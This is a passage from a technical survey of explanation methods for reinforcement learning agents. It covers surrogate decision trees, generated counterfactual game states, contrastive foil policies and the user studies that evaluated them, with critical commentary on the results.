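Distal explanations did significantly better than no explanation in all three scenarios, but significantly better than causal explanations only in the collaborative one. The gains of 7 to 10 points over causal explanations in the other two may be real, but the study was too small to distinguish them from chance. The paper gives two different figures for causal explanations in the adversarial scenario.

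In the collaborative task, participants chose their own next move instead of predicting the agent's. The agent and the participant each controlled part of a divided map and had to build a series of structures that led to an "elite" unit, which the participant then transported to a base. The researchers counted the action that best supported the agent as correct. An explanation that names the step the agent is working towards helps a teammate by revealing part of the plan, but the score measures coordination at least as much as understanding of the agent.

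Participants' ratings followed the same pattern. In the collaborative task, 42% gave distal explanations the top score for understanding, compared with 19% for causal ones. The differences in completeness, sufficiency and satisfaction were also significant. In the other two scenarios, the only significant difference was in sufficiency ratings in the adversarial one.

The distal explanations used both the surrogate tree and the predicted later action, and no group got one without the other, so the study does not show how much each contributed. The gain was large in a task that depended on planning ahead, which suggests that most of it came from the predicted later action. If so, there is little evidence that adding the policy helped anyone.

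In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) test the tree without a distal action. They train a tree to imitate an agent, extract the path for a given state, and have a language model turn that path into an explanation. In their search-and-rescue task, an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. Some states are ambiguous because an engineer who explores every room first and one who clears rubble immediately would make the same next move. For the exploring agents, GPT-4 identified the strategy in 90% of ambiguous states when given the tree's path, and in none when given only examples of the agent's behaviour.

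Twenty-nine people then predicted the agent's next action before and after reading an explanation. The odds of a correct prediction were about four times as high with the tree-based explanations as with none, and did not differ significantly from the odds with a human expert's explanations. Participants could not reliably spot false statements in the explanations. When the current action completed the agent's immediate goal, GPT-4 correctly predicted the following action of rubble-clearing agents only 40% of the time, because the tree's path contained little about what came next. Including a distal action might fix this.

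### What the tree's accuracy justifies

A tree that is right 97% of the time disagrees with the agent on about one action in 38, and one that is right 68% of the time disagrees on almost one in three. When someone asks about an action the agent has already taken, these errors are easy to catch, because the tree's path leads to a different action and the system can decline to answer. But it may have to decline often. Nashed and Goldman (2022) note in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* that people tend to ask for explanations when an agent's behaviour doesn't match their expectations. Unusual actions are probably the ones that a tree with four leaves gets wrong.

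Even when the tree picks the right action, it may do so for the wrong reason. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of a model that predicts arrests from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data, so a surrogate could imitate the model well by using race, but its explanation would wrongly include race as the model's reason. The corridor robot's tree could make the same mistake if its inputs included both the lamp and the floor. In the training data, either one predicts the route with 100% accuracy, so a tree that used the floor would show no errors until the bulb failed.

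Rudin would call the output of such surrogates "trends" or "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. That seems right for the StarCraft II tree, which supports the claim that this agent usually builds supply depots when it has few units and more than two barracks. But the rare exceptions may matter a great deal. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) found that simple surrogates for regression networks (which predict numbers, not actions) could match a network closely and still miss what made it more accurate than simpler models. Similarly, a tree could agree with a game-playing agent on nearly every move and miss the few that win games.

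Zhang and colleagues accept that their explanations may not reflect the agent's actual decision process, and argue that an explanation only has to be faithful enough to be useful. That standard is reasonable for a teammate who wants to know where the engineer is going, but an investigator who wants to know whether the agent would have braked for a cyclist needs a more faithful explanation.

Contrastive answers are the least reliable, because the tree's accuracy was measured on states the agent visited, while the counterfactuals are altered states close to a threshold. If the threshold is slightly off, the answer is wrong. Anyone with access to the agent can check an answer by giving its network the altered state. If the agent builds barracks when it has two, the claim about its behaviour is true, even if the tree is inaccurate elsewhere. This check does not show what happens inside the network.

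Nashed and Goldman do not use a surrogate. Their first causal model keeps the policy fixed, changes features of the state and checks which action the policy then selects. In one example, a robot that will soon break down turns left instead of heading directly for a goal. The method identifies the time to failure, the location and the terrain type as causes, and ranks the time to failure highest. Their second model represents the calculation that produces the policy, so rewards, transition probabilities and the values of future states can also be causes. In another example, the robot gets a reward of 2 for every repair, so it plans to keep returning for repairs and never go to one of the goals, which has a reward of 80. The analysis reveals this flaw in the reward design by showing that changing the goal's reward does not affect the robot's next move.

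In one study, 189 people ranked seven explanations for each of three clips of simulated driving. They preferred the causal explanation for each type of cause where an older method was available for comparison. The study measured preferences and did not test whether the explanations helped anyone predict what the car would do.

The second model also requires known rewards and transition probabilities, and an agent that derives its policy from them. A network trained by trial and error doesn't derive its policy this way, so the model would explain what an ideal planner would choose. This would again explain why the action would be a good idea.

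## Showing a changed state in which the agent would act differently

Giving the agent's own network an altered state can check a surrogate's answer, but it can also replace the surrogate. Some researchers show the user a counterfactual state, which differs little from the actual one but makes the agent choose a different action. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from Pacman, in which the agent moves left instead of taking the fastest path to a pill in the top right corner. The agent may be avoiding a ghost or may have failed to recognise the path. It takes the path in a version of the scene without the ghost, which suggests that it was avoiding the ghost.

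This kind of explanation needs no causal graph and doesn't assume that the agent chooses well, so it can also account for mistakes. For the corridor robot on the morning when the bulb blew, the counterfactual state is the same wet corridor with the lamp lit, and comparing the two states shows that the robot's choice depended on the lamp. To learn which route was better, the user still needs a model of where the routes lead.

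Formally, given a state s, a policy π and an action a′ that the agent did not choose, the problem is to find the state s′ that

minimises d(s, s′) subject to π(s′) = a′

where d measures distance, for example by adding up the differences between pixel values. This is trivial for a robot with one lamp. An agent playing an Atari video game typically receives four greyscale frames of 84 × 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. Samadi, Koufos and colleagues (2024), in *SAFE-RL*, point out that methods which adjust such inputs directly tend to produce adversarial examples, in which changes that mean nothing to a person flip the network's output. An image like that satisfies the formula and explains nothing. A useful s′ must also look like something from the game, and since nobody can write that requirement as an equation, researchers train generative networks on recorded play. Few have tried. Saulières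 found only five methods that explain agents with counterfactual states.

### Removing the action from the image

Matthew Olson and colleagues introduced the first such generator for agents with visual input in *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2019). The generator removes everything that reveals the agent's action from a game state, then redraws the state for a different action.

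An **encoder** does the stripping as it compresses the state s into a code E(s). Olson and colleagues train it against a discriminator, a network that learns to predict the agent's action from the code, while the encoder learns to make that prediction as uncertain as possible. If this works, E(s) contains only the parts of the scene that don't affect the action. For the corridor robot, the code would keep the walls and drop the lamp.

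A **generator** then receives E(s) and π(s), here the probabilities the agent assigns to its actions, and learns to reproduce s. Because E(s) contains no information about the action, the generator must take the action-related details from π(s). Replacing π(s) with probabilities that favour a′ should change those details and leave the rest unchanged.

Choosing the replacement is harder than it sounds. One could set the probability of a′ to 1, but the agent may never produce such an output, and the generator would then receive an input unlike any in its training. Olson and colleagues therefore look for realistic probabilities inside the agent's network. They train a **Wasserstein autoencoder**, which compresses and reconstructs the activations from which the network computes its action probabilities. To explain a decision, the method goes through these steps:

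1. Compute the agent's activations for s and compress them.
2. Move through the compressed space by gradient descent, in small steps that each bring the agent's output closer to a′.
3. Pass the resulting action probabilities to the generator, along with E(s).

The search stays close to activations that occur in real play, because those are the ones the autoencoder has learned to reconstruct. But the training doesn't test what the agent does when it receives the finished image. Huber and colleagues think this is one reason the images produced the intended action only 17% to 28% of the time in their tests. The method also requires extensive access to the agent's network.

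### Treating each action as a type of image

Huber and colleagues simplify the problem by treating it as image translation, in which a network turns, for example, a photo of a horse into one of a zebra and leaves the background alone. They sort recorded states by the action the agent chose, so "move left" states are one type of image and "move right" states are another. They create a counterfactual state by translating a state from one type to the other. Because their agents have five or six actions, they use StarGAN, an existing system in which a single generator can translate between many types.

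The generator G takes a state and a target action. Its opponent, the discriminator, has two outputs: a score D_src for how real a frame looks, and a prediction D_cls of the agent's action. Training combines three losses:

- The adversarial loss pushes the discriminator to score real frames above generated ones, and the generator to raise the scores of its own frames. A penalty on the discriminator's gradient keeps the contest stable.
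- The classification loss on real frames is −log D_cls(a | s), which teaches the discriminator to predict the agent's action. On generated frames it is −log D_cls(a′ | G(s, a′)), which teaches the generator to draw frames that the discriminator associates with a′.
- The reconstruction loss is ‖s − G(G(s, a′), a)‖₁. The generator translates a frame to the target action and back again, and the loss adds up every difference from the original.

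The reconstruction loss has ten times the weight of the other two. It keeps s′ close to s only indirectly, because a generator that moved every ghost would incur no reconstruction loss if it could move them all back.

The D_cls output is a surrogate policy that learns to imitate the agent, so a generated frame can satisfy it without changing what the agent does. The images still produced the intended action 46% to 70% of the time, far more often than Olson and colleagues' images. The method works on any agent whose behaviour one can record, but it learns whatever distinguishes the two sets of frames. For the corridor robot, it would probably both darken the lamp and dry the floor, although only the lamp affects the policy's choice of action.

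Recorded play makes poor training data because consecutive frames are almost identical, a trained agent repeats the same few trajectories, and some actions are much more common than others. Huber and colleagues made the agent act at random 20% of the time to reach more varied states, then discarded the frames in which the action was random. They also removed duplicates and discarded examples of the common actions until all actions were equally frequent. For one agent, this cleaning raised the share of images with the intended effect from 45% to 59%.

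According to the appendix to *GANterfactual-RL* (2023), cleaning reduced the 400,000 frames for each of three Pacman agents to 277,045, 230,450 and 40,580. The smallest set belongs to an agent that stays alive about nine times as long as the others, probably by repeating much the same behavior. StarGAN, which its developers had tuned on photos of faces, normally flips some training images horizontally. Huber and colleagues explain in the appendix that they turned this off because a mirrored Atari frame is often impossible in the game or calls for a different action.

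### Finding an agent that can't see its own cannon

Olson and colleagues tested their images on people with no expertise in machine learning. They used Space Invaders, a game in which the player moves a laser cannon along the bottom of the screen and shoots at descending aliens. They trained a normal agent and a flawed one that could not see the cannon, then asked participants to identify the flawed agent. Participants did this more successfully with the generated images than with an explanation that used the most similar real frames from the game.

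In the flawed agent's counterfactual states, other objects change but the cannon stays where it is, which suggests that the agent doesn't use the cannon's position. This is probably hard to see by comparing real frames, because two moments in a game differ in many ways at once, often including the position of the cannon.

Huber and colleagues found the same pattern with their own generator. In their examples, they asked for the opposite of the agent's chosen action. Neither generator moved the cannon for the flawed agent, but both sometimes moved it for the normal one. They note that this is an easy test, because participants only have to notice that an object never changes. To understand an agent's strategy, people also need to see how objects have to change.

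### Telling Pacman agents apart

For a harder test, Huber and colleagues trained three Pacman agents on different rewards. In Pacman, eating a power pill turns the ghosts blue for a while, and Pacman can then eat them for many points.

| Agent | Reward during training | Mean game score | Mean steps survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue-ghost | The game's own points, which are highest for blue ghosts | 2,036 | 708 |
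| Power-pill | Points only for eating power pills | 1,488 | 696 |
| Fear-ghosts | 1 for each step without being killed by a ghost | 944 | 6,490 |

The researchers recruited 90 people through Mechanical Turk and split them into three groups of 30. Everyone learned the rules, played the game and passed a quiz. For each agent, participants then saw five important game states and the action the agent took in each. One group saw nothing else. The other two groups could also move a slider that gradually turned each state into a counterfactual state, made by Olson and colleagues' generator for one group and by GANterfactual-RL for the other.

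Participants then selected up to two of six game objects as most important to the agent's strategy. For each of three agents, they got a point if they picked the object its reward depended on, either alone or with Pacman, so the maximum score was 3. Picking one object other than Pacman at random each time would score 0.6 on average.

The group without counterfactual states averaged 0.8, barely better than that. The group shown Olson and colleagues' images averaged 1.18, and the group shown GANterfactual-RL's images averaged 1.65. The GANterfactual-RL group did significantly better than both the group without counterfactual states (p = 0.001) and the group shown Olson and colleagues' images (p = 0.038).

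Huber and colleagues also conclude that the older images helped, but their statistics don't quite support this. They had predicted that those images would mislead people and tested only for that, which gave a p-value of 0.953. A test in the other direction would have given roughly 0.05, which is borderline, and they had not planned that test.

The main result also has a weakness. Huber and colleagues excluded participants who never looked at the counterfactual states, gave nonsensical answers or finished unusually fast. This removed seven people from the GANterfactual-RL group, two from the group with the older images and none from the group without images. The first criterion couldn't apply to the group without images, so inattentive participants were more likely to stay in it and lower its average. The gap is large, so this probably doesn't explain all of it, but 23 people is a small group,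 and the researchers had calculated that they needed 28.

The images did not help with a more practical task. For each pair of agents, participants chose which one should play on their behalf to score more points, and which to survive longer. No group did significantly better than another. The fear-ghosts agent survives longest but scores least, and Huber and colleagues suggest that people assume an agent that survives longer will also score more. Participants may have correctly understood that this agent avoids ghosts but still drawn the wrong conclusion about its score, because a counterfactual state does not show how many points a strategy earns.

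Participants were also less satisfied with Olson and colleagues' counterfactual states than with no counterfactual states, averaging 3.20 rather than 3.77 on a five-point scale (p = 0.004). Huber and colleagues report only that GANterfactual-RL did not increase satisfaction compared with no images, but their one-sided test gave a p-value of 0.996, which strongly suggests that the images lowered satisfaction. Some participants complained about visual artifacts. Interpreting an extra image for every state also takes more work, which may have lowered satisfaction even when the images improved people's answers.

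### Generators that use more of the agent

In SAFE-RL, Samadi and colleagues changed what the generator learns from. Huber and colleagues' generator produces a single frame, which they copy four times before giving it to the agent. An agent that receives four identical frames can't tell which way a ball or a ghost is moving. SAFE-RL generates all four frames, so the motion can change as well.

SAFE-RL also replaces the discriminator's prediction of the action with the agent's own policy. The generator's loss includes −log π(a′ | s′), which is low only if the policy is likely to choose a′ in the generated state. This uses the policy to train the generator, which neither earlier method did, but requires access to the network's weights.

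The last major addition is a saliency map m, which gives each pixel a value between 0 and 1 for its influence on the agent. An added loss, ‖(s − s′) ⊙ (1 − m)‖₁, penalizes the generator more for changing pixels with lower values in the map. In a highway driving task, adding this loss reduced the share of altered pixels from 78% to 55%. A wrong map could steer the generator away from the feature that matters, and Huber and colleagues cite work that questions whether such maps reflect an agent's reasoning.

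Some of the results are easy to interpret. In one highway scene, the agent chose to accelerate. To make it slow down, SAFE-RL surrounded its car with other vehicles, and to make it move left, SAFE-RL blocked the lanes ahead and to the right. Samadi and colleagues argue from the earlier user studies that cleaner images should help people more, but they did not run a user study of their own.

Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, adapted GANterfactual-RL to states that are lists of numbers. Their agent moves bicycles between five stations of a simulated bike-sharing system, which it observes through 38 features. Training the generator took about 16 hours, after which each explanation took less than a millisecond. Three methods that search through the states the agent could reach needed no training, but took between 35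 and 191 seconds per explanation. However, 18% of the generator's states were impossible, for example because a station held more bikes than it had room for.

### Running the agent's experience backwards

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) generate the counterfactual state with a model trained on the agent's own experience. Their agent, DreamerV3, learns a world model, which is a network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. They train a second network on the same experience in reverse, so it predicts the previous state from the later state and the action in between. When a user names the action that the agent should have taken, this reverse model generates the state that would normally have come before that action.

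Seventy people watched agents fail to make coffee in a simulated world with odd recipes, some of which used lava. The researchers had trained each agent in an unchanging environment and then changed one object. Participants had to identify the object and how it had changed, and a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being correct. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots, and 37 also saw the reverse model's output for each snapshot. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

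| What the researchers did | With generated states | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Removed a non-essential object | 27 | 3 |
| Moved an essential object | 86 | 33 |
| Obstructed an essential object | 62 | 27 |
| Removed an essential object | 84 | 42 |
| All scenarios | 65 | 27 |

Participants who saw the generated states also reported more satisfaction, more trust and less mental effort, and took no longer. They responded much better than participants did to the Pacman images, but the task suited the method. Singh and colleagues deliberately overfitted the agents to one layout, so the reverse model's images show roughly what that layout looked like before the tampering, and a user can find the cause by comparing them with the current state. This could be very useful when a household robot fails because someone moved the milk. It is less clear what the method would show for an agent trained in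 varied surroundings, where many different states could have come before the desired action. The reverse model is also trained only to predict images, with no check that the policy would choose the desired action in the state it generates.

### Diffusion models and edits chosen in advance

Most image generators now use diffusion, which starts from noise and removes it step by step. Researchers have used diffusion to explain image classifiers for several years. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025) describes a version that confines changes to a masked region. At every step, the method steers the masked part towards the target label and restores the background outside it. This restricts changes more directly than SAFE-RL's saliency loss, which relies on a penalty.

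Diffusion models have been used to explain agents mainly in self-driving, with a different procedure. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026), an object detector lists the objects in the front-camera image, and a vision-language model proposes at most one edit from a fixed set. A diffusion editor then makes the edit, and the researchers rerun the driving planner with all its other inputs unchanged. The procedure needs only a model that turns images into a plan, so it applies to planners trained by reinforcement learning or by imitating human drivers.

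Olson's and Huber's generators start from a desired action and look for a state that produces it. Here, the user instead chooses a meaningful change to the state and checks whether the action changes. The user knows exactly what each edit was meant to alter, but might have to try many before finding one that changes the action, and has no guarantee that it is the smallest edit that would.

The procedure works well for testing a proposed reason. Some driving models write out their reasoning before they produce a trajectory. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) removes the object cited as the reason, then reruns the model to see whether the reasoning, the trajectory or both change. If only the reasoning changes, the object probably mattered less to the driving than the explanation implied.

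When an edit leaves the agent's action unchanged, the result is informative only if the edit worked. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) removes pedestrians from real camera frames, verifies each removal with a detector, and gives the same edited frames to six driving policies. If a policy's plan stays the same without the pedestrian, there is good reason to suspect that the pedestrian had not affected the plan. But when one of the Pacman generators fails to change the action, the most likely explanation is that it produced a bad image.

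## Comparing the chosen action with the one the questioner expected

A counterfactual state shows when the agent would have acted differently, but not whether acting differently would have turned out better. To find out, one must predict the consequences of the alternative action and compare them with those of the action the agent chose.

*Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) shows how comparing the chosen action with an alternative can answer the "rather than" implied by a "why" question. Suppose someone asks why a car took road A. If we imagine the car on another road and find that the trip would have taken longer, we can explain the choice by saying that road A saved time.

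In *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (2018), van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues applied this reasoning to trained agents. An earlier method by Bradley Hayes and Julie Shah listed the conditions under which a robot tended to take each action. Van der Waa and colleagues objected that such a list describes what the agent does but not why, and becomes unreadable in larger tasks. They thought most users would rather know what consequences to expect, and whether those are good or bad from the agent's point of view. A contrast should also shorten the answer, because it can omit consequences that both courses of action share.

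### Turning a question into a policy

Their example agent crosses a grid from the bottom left corner to the top right. Every step costs a little, forest tiles cost more, and traps and a roaming monster carry a large penalty. A user asks why the agent moves up and then right, instead of moving right until it hits a wall and then up. This foil covers many steps, so the method builds a whole foil policy that follows the user's suggestion:

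1. Train an action-value function Q_I that gives value only to the actions in the question, here "right" until the agent is beside a wall and then "up".
2. Add it to the agent's own action values: Q_f(s, a) = Q_t(s, a) + Q_I(s, a).
3. Apply the agent's usual rule for choosing actions to Q_f. The result is the foil policy.
4. Simulate both policies from the current state, using a known or learned model of the environment.
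5. Translate the simulated steps into concepts such as "next to the monster" or "at the goal", and report the ones that occur under the agent's policy but not under the foil.

Unlike an action influence model, this method needs no hand-drawn causal graph. It lets the foil policy depart from the user's suggestion when that increases the reward enough, rather than forcing the agent through a fixed list of moves. The simulation therefore shows how this particular agent would carry out the suggestion.

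For the foil policy to follow the suggestion at all, the bonus in Q_I has to outweigh the agent's preference for its own action. Van der Waa and colleagues scale the bonus by (1 + ε), where ε is a small margin, and by a weight that shrinks with distance from the state in question:

w = exp(−(d/σ)²)

At a distance of 3σ the weight is about 0.0001, so the foil policy has returned to the agent's normal behaviour. A larger σ makes the detour last longer.

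On a wet morning with the lamp lit, the corridor robot's action values are 7 for the long route and 2 for the short one. The gap is 5, so with ε = 0.1 the bonus for the short route is 5.5. This raises the short route's value to 7.5, above the long route's 7, so the foil policy takes the short route. Over many simulated runs, the average return is 2 for the foil policy and 7 for the robot's own policy. The explanation is that the robot took the long route because it would probably have slipped on the short one.

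This calculation differs from the published formula, which sets the bonus using the foil action's immediate reward minus the chosen action's. For the robot, that difference is −5, which would make the short route even less attractive, so the two terms are presumably in the wrong order. Immediate rewards also leave out later consequences. On open ground in the grid, a step right earns the same reward as a step up, so the foil action would get no bonus even if the agent assigned a higher value to going up. Using the difference between action values avoids both problems.

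Simulating only the most probable path can also mislead. If the foil is the short route at half speed, on which the robot slips 40% of the time, then on the most probable path the robot arrives safely and earns 8. This makes the long route look like a mistake, although half speed earns only 4.8 on average. Averaging over many runs fixes this.

Van der Waa and colleagues showed 82 people pairs of example explanations for the grid and asked which better helped them understand the agent. Participants preferred explanations that covered the whole strategy and gave plenty of information. This preference for detail fits poorly with the idea that contrast helps by shortening the answer. The researchers note that the best next move in this grid was usually obvious, so explanations of single actions may have seemed trivial.

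### Choosing a foil when the question names none

The user in the grid example described the foil in detail, but people often just ask "why?" *Why Someone Asked 'Why'* (Besch and Gerstenberg, 2026) gives the example of the bank robber Willie Sutton, who said he robbed banks "because that's where the money is". Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner wanted to know why he robbed anything at all.

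Besch and Gerstenberg gave 200 people 15 short scenarios, including one in which Sally opens a window in a hot room. One group chose the alternative, or foil, that someone asking "why did Sally open the window?" had in mind. The other groups chose what could happen next (without knowing that Sally would open the window), which alternative was closest to what happened, or what could have happened instead. Answers to "what could have happened instead?" predicted the choice of foil best, with a correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for what could happen next. So a good guess at the foil has to take the actual event into account. Among language models, Llama-3.1-70B matched the most common human choice of foil in 12 of the 15 scenarios, GPT-5.2 in 10 and Qwen2.5-7B in 5.

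Methods for explaining agents mostly use simple rules to choose the foil, the action that the agent's choice is compared with. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) use the agent's second-best action as the default foil because they consider it the most likely alternative. Their system, COViz, forces a simulated car to take that action, lets the policy drive for seven more steps, and shows the resulting path beside the real one.

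The second-best action is easy to compute, but it reflects the agent's ranking, not the user's expectations. If the corridor robot could also drive at half speed, its second choice on a wet morning would be the short route at half speed, worth 4.8. A user who has only seen it take the short route at full speed is probably asking why it didn't do that this time. When an agent has many similar actions, the second-best may be almost identical to the chosen one, so comparing them would explain very little.

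*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) avoids guessing which foil the user has in mind. BDI agents follow hand-written plans based on explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. If the user names no foil, the method combines the explanations for every valid one. A valid foil must be a possible first step of another option at a point where the plan offered a choice. The combined answer always covers the intended foil if that foil is valid, but the user has to find the relevant part.

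### Foils that cover a whole policy

Sometimes a user wants to know how the agent as a whole would have to change to do better or worse. Deshmukh and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanation Policies in RL*, address this with a method called COUNTERPOL. Given a policy π₀ and a target return, it searches for the policy π that minimises

|J(π) − R_target| + k · D_KL(π₀ ‖ π)

Here J(π) is the policy's expected return. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D_KL is 0 when both policies give every action the same probability, and grows as those probabilities differ more. The constant k weights the divergence.

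If half of all days are wet and the lamp works, the corridor robot averages 8.5. Taking the short route on one wet day in five would lower this to 8, and so would taking the long route on one dry day in three. The wet-day change has the smaller divergence (0.11 compared with 0.20), so it is the counterfactual policy for a target of 8. It shows that the robot loses more from a wrong choice on a wet day than on a dry one.

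The penalty can keep the policy too close to the original to reach a distant target, so Deshmukh and colleagues replace π₀ with the current policy after every few training steps. Starting from an agent with a return of 500 in CartPole, a pole-balancing task, they aimed for 450, 250 and 50 and reached 452, 246 and 56. But with these replacements, the penalty limits only the change since the last one, so the final policy may differ from the original far more than necessary. For another CartPole agent, lowering the return from 368 to 250 took 1,340 replacements, while lowering it to 50 took only 108. Rachum and colleagues add that several policies may be equally close to the original, and that k needs tuning for each task. Deshmukh and colleagues use values of k from 1 to 100,000.

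The results can still be useful for diagnosis. One agent in LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing, had a return of about 50. It dropped quickly after covering half the distance and landed near the right-hand flag instead of between the two flags. The counterfactual policy for a target return of 150 descended evenly and slowed down before landing, while the one for −50 landed even further to the right. Deshmukh and colleagues prove that when the target is the highest possible return, the objective becomes the one that standard "trust region" training algorithms already use. The explanation of how to improve the agent is then to train it more.

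Users can't express a wish such as "stay away from the cliffs" as a target return. *Generating Explainable Counterfactual Policies through Temporal Logic Queries* (Lequen, Legrand-Lixon and Saulières, 2026) lets them write such wishes in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. In the paper's example, an agent takes the shortest path past some cliffs to the corner of a map. A user can ask what the agent would do if it also had to eventually collect a treasure, or always stay on safe tiles.

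The method turns each formula into a reward machine, which tracks what has happened so far and assigns rewards accordingly. For instance, the agent gains 1 for collecting the treasure and loses 1 for breaking a safety rule. Another reward machine rewards the agent for following its original policy. A learning algorithm then searches for a set of policies that balance these objectives differently, so the user can see how far the agent must depart from its original policy to satisfy each request. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2023), in *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries*, had already used a related logic to check whether a team of agents could complete tasks in an order the user specified.

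Lequen and colleagues' method requires neither the agent's action values nor the reward function used to train it, so it works on agents of unknown origin. But the comparison can't show what the agent gains by its usual behaviour. It may reveal that fetching the treasure requires a longer walk, but not whether training penalised long walks. The method also assumes that actions have no random effects, so it could not handle the wet floor in the robot example.

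### Changing a sequence of actions

In some tasks, an action is a quantity, such as a dose of insulin, and there is no list of alternatives to choose from. Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, look for a sequence of actions that earns more than the recorded one while changing it as little as possible. They measure the change as

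D = Σ |aₜ − a′ₜ| / (|aₜ| + δ)

where aₜ is the recorded action, a′ₜ is the alternative, and δ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Doubling a dose therefore adds about 1 to the distance, whether the dose was large or small.

In one example, an hour of simulated diabetes treatment had a return of 12.8. An alternative sequence of doses, at a distance of 1.13 from the original, had a return of 13.7 and followed a rule to inject 0.03 units whenever blood glucose fell below 100 mg/dL. To find such sequences, Dong and colleagues train a new policy on the usual rewards and subtract a multiple of the distance, D, at the end of each episode.

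In a version of LunarLander with continuous controls, an improved action sequence was found for 81% of test trajectories. Rerunning the original policy several times per trajectory produced an improvement for 61%, so some of the improvements are probably due to luck or to random variation in the recorded actions. A higher return alone therefore doesn't prove that the new actions were better.

Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TalkToAgent*, use language models to build foils from ordinary questions. Their agent controls two pumps that feed four connected water tanks. Users can ask about a specific action (setting a pump to 2.5 volts), a style of behaviour ("more conservative") or an entirely different controller. For "more conservative", the system smooths the agent's recorded actions:

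a′ₜ = a′ₜ₋₁ + α(aₜ − a′ₜ₋₁)

With α = 0.3, if the agent jumps from 2 to 4 volts and stays there, the foil goes to 2.6 and then to 3.02. The smoothed sequence doesn't react to the water levels it produces, so it may perform worse than a controller designed to be cautious.

If the user asks about a different controller, such as one that only switches the pumps between two settings, a language model writes the foil policy as code. A second model checks that the code does what the user asked, and a third suggests repairs when it fails. GPT-4.1 assigned 97.5% of 90 test questions to the right kind of explanation when given a few examples. In tests with 10 requests for new controllers, the repair step substantially reduced failures and the number of attempts. Checking the code is essential because a foil that misrepresents the user's idea could make the agent's choice look good without justification.

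One user question was about a tank whose level first moved the wrong way after a change of target. The system simulated the opposite pump behaviour, which reduced the problem in that tank but worsened it in another and lowered overall performance. This result could help an engineer understand why the agent allows the initial movement in the wrong direction.

### When does contrast help people?

Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, compared contrastive explanations with complete ones. Participants used a decision tree describing Bob's policy to predict his next move in a maze. In the complete version, every leaf of the tree named an action. In the contrastive version, some leaves indicated that Bob does the same as Alice, whose simple policy participants had memorised: go up in the lower half of the maze, go down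 in the upper half, and stay put if blocked.

The researchers varied the size of each tree, using four or five leaves for small trees and nine or ten for large ones. Of 87 recruits, 36 failed the practice questions. The remaining 51 each answered eight questions, one for each combination of size and explanation type. The table shows which version participants answered faster and rated as easier, where the difference was significant, and the percentage of correct predictions.

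| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Faster | Rated easier | Correct, complete | Correct, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | Neither (p = 0.052) | Complete | 86 | 80 |
| Small | Large | Complete | Complete | 83 | 72 |
| Large | Small | Neither (p = 0.68) | Neither | 84 | 92 |
| Large | Large | Complete | Neither | 90 | 80 |

Contrastive trees were never significantly better, even when they were half the size, and none of the differences in accuracy was significant. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that keeping Alice's policy in mind took extra effort, although 98% of participants could recall it when tested. They also expect contrastive explanations to work better when a complete description is too large to follow, which their study did not test.

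This is good evidence against using contrast merely to shorten a description. It has much less bearing on van der Waa and colleagues' proposal, because nobody in the study learned what would have happened if Bob had moved differently. Bob's policy was a randomly generated set of rules with no goal, so there were no better or worse consequences to compare. Also, someone who asks "why not the short route?" already has the foil in mind and doesn't need to memorise it.

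### Was the better outcome the reason for the choice?

An action can be better than the alternative even if the agent did not choose it for that reason. Like an action influence model, simulated outcomes would show that the robot made a mistake on the morning when the bulb blew, but not why.

For some agents, a difference in estimated return does determine the choice. Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz (2021), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI*, note that value-based methods maximise reward explicitly through a value function. Such an agent estimates the return of each action and normally takes the one with the highest estimate. The explanation should then use the agent's own estimates instead of simulated returns. If the corridor robot worked this way, it would estimate a return of 10 for the short route and 7 for the long one when the lamp was dark, because the floor had always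 been dry in that case. These estimates explain why it wrongly chose the short route, and that route's simulated return of 2 shows how wrong the estimate was.

Amitai and colleagues trained value-based driving agents with separate estimates for changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane. In two studies, participants ranked the agents' preferences more accurately when they saw both these estimates and the simulated outcomes than when they saw only one. Amitai and colleagues describe the outcomes as answering "what if?" and the estimates as answering "why?", so they don't claim that a simulated alternative gives the agent's reason.

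Even with a value-based agent, an estimate of 2 doesn't show that the agent predicted slipping. The network may have learned to associate a lit lamp with a low value for the short route, in which case the explanation "because it would slip" comes from the simulator rather than from anything the agent computed.

The reply fails for many other agents. In actor-critic methods, one network selects the action, and another estimates returns to guide the first one's training. Deshmukh and colleagues' agents, Dong and colleagues' insulin controller and Kim and colleagues' pump controller were trained this way. For these agents, a higher return helps explain why training made the action more likely, but the network that now selects the action need not estimate returns.

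## Finding which decisions caused an outcome and who is responsible

The methods described so far start from an action and look for its reasons or likely results. After an accident, people start from the outcome, such as a robot slipping or a patient dying, and want to know which of the recorded decisions caused it. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) separates general claims, such as "smoking causes lung cancer", from claims about one event, such as "the faulty brakes caused this crash, and the rain did not". A cause in the second kind of claim, like the faulty brakes, is called an actual cause.

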